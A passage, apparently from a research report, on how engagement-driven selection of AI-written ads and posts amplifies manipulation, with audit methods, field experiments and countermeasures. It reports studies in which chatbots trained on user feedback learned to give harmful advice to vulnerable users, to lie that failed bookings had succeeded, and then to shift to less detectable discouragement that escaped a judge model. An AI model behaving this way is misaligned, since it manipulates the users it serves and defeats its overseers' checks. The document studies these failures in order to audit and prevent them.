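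Breaking the comparison into stages can help show where the share of manipulative messages grows. As described earlier, Meta's workflow uses a predictive model to screen messages before a live test. If manipulative variants make up 2% of what the generator writes, 5% of what the predictive model lets through and 12% of the views, the model multiplied their share by 2.5 and the live stage by another 2.4. An auditor who looked only at the live test would miss the increase caused by the predictive model.

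An imperfect judge can hide most of the effect. With the error rates used above, it would flag 11.6% of variants and 19.4% of views, so the ratio would appear to be 1.7 instead of 6. False alarms among the honest variants swamp the difference. The auditor can correct each rate with

true rate = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

which recovers the 2% and the 12%. This works only if the judge is equally accurate on popular and unpopular variants. A judge that mistakes vivid writing for manipulation would flag more of the popular variants if readers like vivid writing, and would report selection for manipulation where there was none.

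### Why failed variants matter

Suppose an outsider can see only the 50 most-viewed advertisements and finds that six of them are manipulative. The generator may have written manipulative advertisements 12% of the time, the same rate as in this sample, or it may have written them 2% of the time and audience selection raised the share. The outsider cannot tell which happened from the most-viewed advertisements alone. The company would need to fix the generator in the first case and the selection metric in the second.

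The companies that produced or tested the variants hold most of the failed ones. The platform has the advertisements that ran briefly and lost, and if its own tool wrote the text, it may also have the suggestions that advertisers rejected. An advertiser that uses an outside model may have kept its rejected drafts. On social feeds, creators can delete posts that performed poorly. Rijo reports that Meta's public archive leaves out US commercial advertisements once they stop running, so the losing advertisements in a test disappear from it while the winner remains.

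### How many items a test needs

Even an auditor with every variant may have too few to detect a change. Two conventions determine how many are enough. A 5% significance level means accepting a one-in-20 risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and 80% power means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. For two groups of equal size with manipulation rates p₁ and p₂,

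items per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

El and Zou's experiments with simulated audiences provide realistic rates. The table shows how many items each group needs, first with a classifier that makes no mistakes and then with one that catches 88% of manipulative items and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones.

| Change in the true rate | Perfect classifier | Imperfect classifier |
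|---|---|---|
| 1.66% to 4.79% | About 500 | About 2,900 |
| 2.28% to 2.60% | About 36,000 | About 264,000 |

The gap between the rows is so large because the formula divides by the square of the difference. El and Zou tested 1,024 messages per group, which was more than enough to detect the larger change but far too few to detect the smaller one. If a company checks a few hundred advertisements before and after retraining its generator and finds no significant difference, that is little evidence against a small increase. Even a rise of 0.32 percentage points means 3.2 million more manipulative views per billion.

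The formula also assumes the items are independent. Fifty light rewrites of one winning advertisement contain much less information than fifty separately written ones.

### Harm that averages hide

In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot learned to give harmful advice to the 2% of users who rewarded it, while treating everyone else well. The average rate of harmful replies across all users may not reveal this, and can even fall. Suppose that before retraining, 2% of replies are harmful for every kind of user. Afterwards, the rate falls to 1% for most users but rises to 40% for the vulnerable 2%. The overall rate drops from 2% to about 1.8%, so the company could report that its model had become safer.

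Checking vulnerable users separately would expose the problem with a few dozen conversations, but identifying those users is difficult. Jiang, Li and colleagues dealt with this by writing pairs of messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". They measured how much more a business goal increased exploitation for the first message than for the second.

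For the nine models with downloadable weights, the difference was 10.4 percentage points for money worries and 6.7 for anxiety. For customers who said they didn't understand the subject, it was −3.4, meaning the business goal increased exploitation less for them than for well-informed customers. Pooling the groups would have obscured this variation between them. An auditor could send the same pairs to a chatbot before and after it was retrained on engagement, with no business goal in the prompt, to see whether training had taught it to single people out.

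Advertising needs a similar check because a reach-weighted rate counts views, not people. If the million views in the example went to 100,000 people who saw ten advertisements each, the 120,000 manipulative views could be spread evenly, at roughly one per person, or concentrated among 12,000 people who saw only manipulative advertisements.

### What an advertising library reveals

Outsiders can do large studies with public data. Reset Tech's *Clickbait Cures* (2026) draws on 350,549 Facebook advertisements launched between 2020 and 2026 for 390 health products. Researchers found them by searching Meta's Ad Library for repeated phrases, product names and known advertisers. Many of the advertisements promised to cure diabetes or other chronic diseases, and some urged people to stop taking prescribed medicine.

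People did coordinate this campaign. About 15% of the 22,320 pages that ran the advertisements belonged to a single network, whose pages had invented names, near-identical descriptions and Estonian phone numbers. The slogan "Why are the pharmacies silent?" appeared in at least 3,000 advertisements across the EU's official languages. Looking for coordination worked well here, but it can't show whether the advertisers wrote their most effective claims deliberately or found them through testing.

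The library's EU reach figures allow a rough version of the comparison between items and views. Advertisements beginning "Hemorrhoids will disappear forever if you stop eating these foods!" made up 0.09% of the collection but 0.33% of its total reach. Those attacking the diabetes drug metformin made up 0.35% of the collection but only 0.10% of its reach. Audiences may have preferred the hemorrhoid claim, but Meta also deleted most of the metformin advertisements, which could have cut their reach short, and the advertisers may have spent more on the hemorrhoid ones. Both claims are misleading, so the comparison doesn't show how honest advertisements would have done.

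The total reach of almost 878 million should also be read with caution, because Meta counts each person once per advertisement, so someone who saw 50 of them counts 50 times. AI Forensics' *Meta's Failing Ad Moderation* (2025) found more than 46,000 deceptive health advertisements that Meta had displayed over 292 million times in Europe. Displays and reach are different measures, so the two totals can't be compared directly.

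The researchers also couldn't find video advertisements through keyword searches, and Meta gave no reach figures outside the EU. They had no click or sales figures for individual advertisements, no prompts and no unpublished drafts. Google's archive was even harder to use because it can't be searched by an advertisement's wording, and 122 advertisements disappeared from it within about a month of the last collection. A Meta spokeswoman said the company would remove any advertisements that broke its rules, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook, Google ‘profited from adverts for illegal medicines’, report claims* (2026). Removal protects users, but Reset Tech (2024) had already complained that Meta's deletions made the campaign harder to study.

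Ad libraries hold somewhat more information about political advertising. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025) used a Meta dataset that describes the audience each advertiser targeted with ads about politics and social issues. However, *Towards Detecting Persuasion on Social Media* (2025) notes that Meta gives spending and reach only as ranges and omits the finest targeting details. A range such as 10,000 to 50,000 views would make the sixfold ratio in the earlier example very uncertain.

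### Researcher access, simulated users and holdout groups

In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data from the largest platforms. They have been able to request public data since 2023. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) reports that a procedure for non-public data followed in July 2025 and that an online request portal opened that October. National regulators oversee the requests, and researchers must disclose their funding and explain how they will protect the data (*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2025). The route may now cover chatbots too, since the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large services in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

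*Puppets or partners?* reports that platforms have delayed or refused requests for public data, and that researchers may struggle to specify non-public data they have never seen. The data needed to study audience selection is fairly simple to specify, though: every variant in a test, including those that lost, with its dates, views, clicks and spending, and a record of which earlier variant it came from. The rules don't make clear whether platforms have to provide all of this.

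Public data can have large gaps too. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used accounts they controlled to simulate users and record more than 4,000 posts recommended by TikTok and Instagram around elections in 2024 and 2025. They then looked for the same posts through the companies' official research tools. Up to half of the posts were missing, along with up to 83% of the accompanying data. The researchers found systematic gaps, which could distort both the item rate and the reach-weighted rate more than random gaps would. Both companies have since changed what they provide.

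Simulated users can also find material missing from archives. Reset Tech's test accounts saw YouTube videos for health products that the researchers couldn't find in Google's library. An auditor could create two accounts that differ only in their interest in insomnia to check whether a platform sends the frightening sleep advertisements mainly to worried people. But a handful of simulated users can't show how many real people saw the same thing, or which variants performed worse.

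A holdout group gives the clearest evidence that selection is responsible for manipulative content. The platform shows randomly chosen variants to a random group of users, while everyone else sees the variants that get the most engagement. If manipulative variants make up 2% of views in the holdout group and 12% elsewhere, the difference comes from selection, because the same generator supplied both groups. Most commercial systems lack this control, which the DarwinTunes experiment had. Only the platform can run the test, and it loses some revenue by showing the holdout group less effective advertisements.

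A holdout group shown randomly chosen variants can still miss harm that has built up over time. If the generator has been rewriting its most successful variants for a year, even a random choice from its latest batch will have traits that earlier audiences selected. To measure their effect, the platform would have to keep a copy of the original generator and prompts, and continue producing variants from them without using click data.

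## How to change what gets selected

The sleep-supplement company could limit what its generator writes, rank the variants by something other than clicks, or stop using the winning variants to guide the next batch. Platforms can also change which content earns money. Most of the field evidence concerns hostile posts and scam advertisements, so it applies only indirectly to manipulation that nobody planned.

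### Limiting and screening variants

One option is a list of approved claims. Someone who knows about sleep checks 20 statements once, and the generator may rephrase them but not add others. This takes far less work than checking 500 advertisements, and it may not reduce sales much. In the British experiment on political persuasion, telling a model to use fabricated information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

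However, the list doesn't exclude a question like "Do you know what last night did to your brain?", which makes no claim, or a frightening picture beside an approved sentence. If these get more clicks, the test will favour them.

The company can also screen finished variants before testing them. Suppose its software catches 88% of false variants, as GPT-4.1 did when researchers told it which tactic to look for. If each of the 12 false advertisements has the same independent chance of being missed, there is a 78% chance that the software misses at least one. Under the earlier assumption that a false variant always beats the honest ones, that is also the chance that a false advertisement wins. Reducing it to 5% would require a filter that catches 99.6% of false variants.

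An imperfect filter becomes less effective over repeated rounds of selection. Suppose ten of the 12 false variants state the lie outright, two only hint at it, and both kinds get equally many clicks. Suppose also that the software catches 95% of the outright lies but 30% of the hints. In the first round it catches 84% of the false variants, and hints make up 74% of those that pass. If each new batch of false variants has the same mixture as those that passed the round before, the software catches 47% in the second round and 32% in the third. This happens even if nobody tries to evade the filter. A variant's success depends on its clicks multiplied by its chance of passing, so any kind of manipulation that the filter misses has an advantage.

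Screening out outright lies can still help even if hints get through, because a hint may mislead fewer people. Staff can also read each round's winner and a random sample of the variants that passed the filter, then use what they find to update it.

### Changing the selection metric

The company could ask some viewers whether an advertisement was useful and add their answers to the click results. Suppose that, in the earlier model of honest appeal, manipulative pull and luck, the survey score includes honest appeal and its own luck, and counts as much as engagement. The winner of 100 variants then depends on how viewers' answers treat manipulation:

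| Selection metric | Winner's honest appeal | Winner's manipulative pull |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement alone | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| With a survey that penalises manipulation by half a point per unit | 2.01 | 0.50 |
| With a survey that ignores manipulation | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| With a survey that rewards manipulation as much as honest appeal | 1.59 | 1.59 |

Surveys reduce manipulation even when they don't ask about it, because the answers give more weight to honest appeal. But they make manipulation slightly worse if people endorse it in their answers.

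The Twitter audit found signs of both effects, since ranking by stated preference reduced anger but not attacks on the readers' opponents. Milli and colleagues then changed how they broke ties, choosing tweets without such attacks when a reader had rated several equally. This greatly reduced hostility without filling the feed with tweets from the reader's own side. Both feeds were simulations that drew on about 20 tweets per person, so they can't show what would have happened to engagement.

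Deceptive advertisements are less likely to win if the company selects by refunds and repeat purchases, but these are rare and take time to appear. An advertisement with 2,000 views might get 20 clicks and only one sale, so luck would decide most tests. If the company waits three weeks for refunds before each new batch, it can run about 17 rounds a year instead of 52, which also slows any drift toward manipulation.

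A platform can also keep using engagement but change how much each kind counts. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of 715 American X users. Replies made up only 6.8% of their interactions, but people often replied to posts that conflicted with their values, and the algorithm seemed to show them more such posts as a result. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the company had since given predicted replies 15 times the weight when the post came from a friend. He said this cut "ragebait", posts that provoke angry replies, by an order of magnitude. Bier made the claim in a post on X, not in a published study, but if he is right, a platform can remove much of this material and still use engagement as its metric.

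### Field experiments on re-ranked feeds

Researchers can now test other rankings without a platform's help by using browser extensions that rearrange the feed before the user sees it. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model scored political posts on eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. The extension treated a post as hostile if it had at least four.

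After three days with their usual feeds, some participants had hostile posts moved down for a week, others had more of them inserted, and control groups' feeds stayed the same. Moving hostile posts down cut exposure to them by 91% compared with the control group. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), these participants ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Participants who saw more hostile posts became 2.5 degrees colder. Each change is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

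Sources differ on how the calmer feed affected engagement. The team's 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, found no statistically significant change in time spent on X or in the rates of liking and reposting. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the published version found that people with the calmer feed spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, though they engaged slightly more often with what they saw. The calmer feed therefore probably reduced the time people spent on X, but not by much.

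Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test. They followed 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the same election. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and everyone else got one of five alternatives:

- The first moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning.
- The second did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
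- The third recommended posts that went against stereotypes of the two parties.
- The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value.
- The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views.

Together, the five feeds narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees. Only the second and fifth had statistically significant effects on polarisation on their own. The feed based on cross-party approval did not, and it reduced time spent on X. But this was a weak test of cross-party approval, because a model predicted the approval and no Republicans or Democrats had rated the posts.

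Averaged over the five feeds, daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X. The rise on X suggests that a platform's existing ranking doesn't always maximise even the time people spend there. Users reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes.

The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers could control the whole ranking. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 users. Before the 2024 election, a feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed did, and nearly 80% more afterwards. A third feed gave less prominence to the most prolific posters and to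 posts likely to be toxic. After the election, people with this feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based one. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they posted, liked or shared.

Abandoning personalised ranking altogether has much greater drawbacks. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), users who saw randomly chosen posts spent 35% less time online over a month and shared 20% fewer toxic posts. Those who had previously seen the fewest toxic posts saw more of them, about 13 instead of 10, because their personalised feeds had been filtering them out.

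Removing toxic posts can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In a study of 664 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid toxic posts in the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same proportion of non-toxic posts had no such effect. Users whose feeds were filtered for toxicity also felt lonelier, and the harm was greater for those whose feeds contained more posts from peers, perhaps because the filter hid what people they knew were arguing about. If so, a platform could avoid much of the harm by filtering advertisements and mass-produced videos more strictly than posts by friends.

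Browser extensions change what only a few thousand people see, so creators have no reason to post anything different. If a whole platform changed its ranking, creators would start copying a different set of successful posts, and the effects could be much larger. Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* says that team members are building software that will let Bluesky users choose such feeds. That may help test whether creators would respond this way.

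### Limiting what the next generator inherits

Developers who retrain on engagement can penalise the new model for differing from an earlier one, as Meta did with AdLlama. By the d²/2 rule given earlier, a KL divergence limit of 0.5 allows manipulation to rise by at most one standard deviation. The rise stays within one standard deviation over any number of rounds if the developer always measures from the original model, but it can reach five standard deviations after five rounds if each round measures from the previous version.

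A limit on the model's average divergence from the original can allow harm to a small group. If the model becomes three standard deviations more manipulative towards 2% of users and doesn't change for anyone else, the divergence is 4.5 for those users but 0.09 on average. Penalizing divergence also restricts honest improvements and preserves any manipulation in the original model.

Other safeguards train the model on examples of safe behaviour or filter harmful examples out of its training data. Williams and colleagues tried both on the chatbots that had learned to manipulate simulated users. First, they mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests could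 conclude that the problem was solved.

Researchers had another language model judge each conversation and removed those it judged harmful from the training data. They tested four versions: a general instruction, a longer set of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead talked users out of making the trip. The judge detected the lie more easily than the discouragement, so training favoured the discouragement.

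Missed cases explain only part of the failure. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline ones. Training on conversations just below the threshold can still push a model toward what users reward. The trials show how such safeguards can fail, but not how often they would with real customers.

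A developer could prevent a model from learning manipulation through audience feedback by keeping all clicks, likes and ratings out of its training data, but would also lose genuine information about what people find useful. Manipulative traits could still pass from old content to new, because marketers could paste last week's most successful content into this week's prompt.

### Changing what earns money

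Platforms that pay by total views reward creators for posting in bulk. Suppose a creator posts 500 clips, and one gets a million views while the other 499 get 100 each. The total is about 1.05 million views, but the average is about 2,100 per clip. Paying by the average would remove most of the reward for posting in bulk, although creators might respond by deleting their failures or spreading them over several accounts. Paying by the average also wouldn't stop a manipulative clip from being the one that succeeds.

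It is unclear whether YouTube's July 2025 rule on mass-produced and repetitious content has reduced how much of it is uploaded or watched. Kapwing's figures for AI slop on YouTube each describe a single moment, so they don't measure the rule's effect. Measuring that would require comparing the share of uploads and views going to mass-produced videos before and after the change, preferably with the same comparison for a platform that did not change its rules.

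Withholding payment for deceptive content targets manipulation more directly. A platform or brand could hold a creator's commission for a month and cancel it if a check finds a false claim. But if a false video sells three times as much as an honest one, the creator still earns more by lying unless the check catches at least two-thirds of false videos. Adding a fine lowers that threshold, but only if the creator can't avoid the fine by opening a new account.

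According to PYMNTS, Meta banned advertisers only when its software estimated at least a 95% likelihood of fraud, and charged higher rates to suspected scammers below that threshold. Horwitz and Tham report for Reuters that the higher rates were meant to deter them. But a higher price drives out the least profitable scams first, so those that remain probably take the most money from their victims. Meta's personalisation also tends to show more scam advertisements to people who have clicked on one. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the internal documents behind these reports "present a selective view" of the company's approach.

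### Acting alone or under a common rule

A company that gives up manipulative advertisements may lose views to one that doesn't. Suppose two rivals start with equal advertising, the one that still uses manipulative advertisements gets 10% more clicks for the same money, and each month they split the available views in proportion to their clicks the month before. After a year, the manipulative company has about three-quarters of the views. Selection then acts on companies as well as advertisements, even if the honest company has chosen an excellent metric for its own tests.

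When researchers hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and YouTube, users spent less time there but made up for some of it on other platforms such as Reddit, ProMarket reports. A platform that filters alone therefore loses some attention to its rivals. A rule that applied to all platforms would leave users with fewer places to find the same material.

Defenders of voluntary restraint reply that sellers already have reason to be honest because they depend on their reputation and repeat customers. How strong that reason is depends partly on how many customers discover a lie. Suppose the supplement company makes $15 on a first bottle and another $150 from each customer who stays, and a lie brings in 50% more customers. If everyone who discovers the lie leaves, lying is unprofitable once more than about 37% of customers discover it. Far more than 37% would discover a lie about a kettle, but they might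 not discover one about a sleep supplement, because few buyers can test its claims. Sellers who never expect a second purchase have no repeat sales to lose, and those who can return under a new name can escape a bad reputation.

Verifying advertisers' identities makes it harder for them to start again under a new name. According to a Reuters report based on Meta's internal documents (Carrier Management, 2025), Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. It decided to do so only where the law required it. Google announced in 2020 that it would verify all advertisers, without waiting for a general legal requirement, and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them. Restraint is therefore possible despite competition, at least for a company as large as Google.

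Whether a legal rule changes which advertisements a platform runs partly depends on the size of the penalty. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta's staff, in internal assessments, expected revenue from risky advertisements to "almost certainly exceed the cost of any regulatory settlement". Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines could exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied before the deadline.

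Taiwan's government says that investment scam ads then fell by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%. It had also introduced its own AI scanning and a public reporting system, so verification alone doesn't explain the falls. Meta's own tests in markets with mandatory verification found an immediate fall of up to 29%. Stone told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that user reports of scams had halved worldwide in a year.

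Meta's documents also show that when an unverified advertiser had chosen several countries, the delivery software stopped showing its advertisements in Taiwan and showed them more often in the others. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue that way, and its staff noted that the harm moved to those countries as well.
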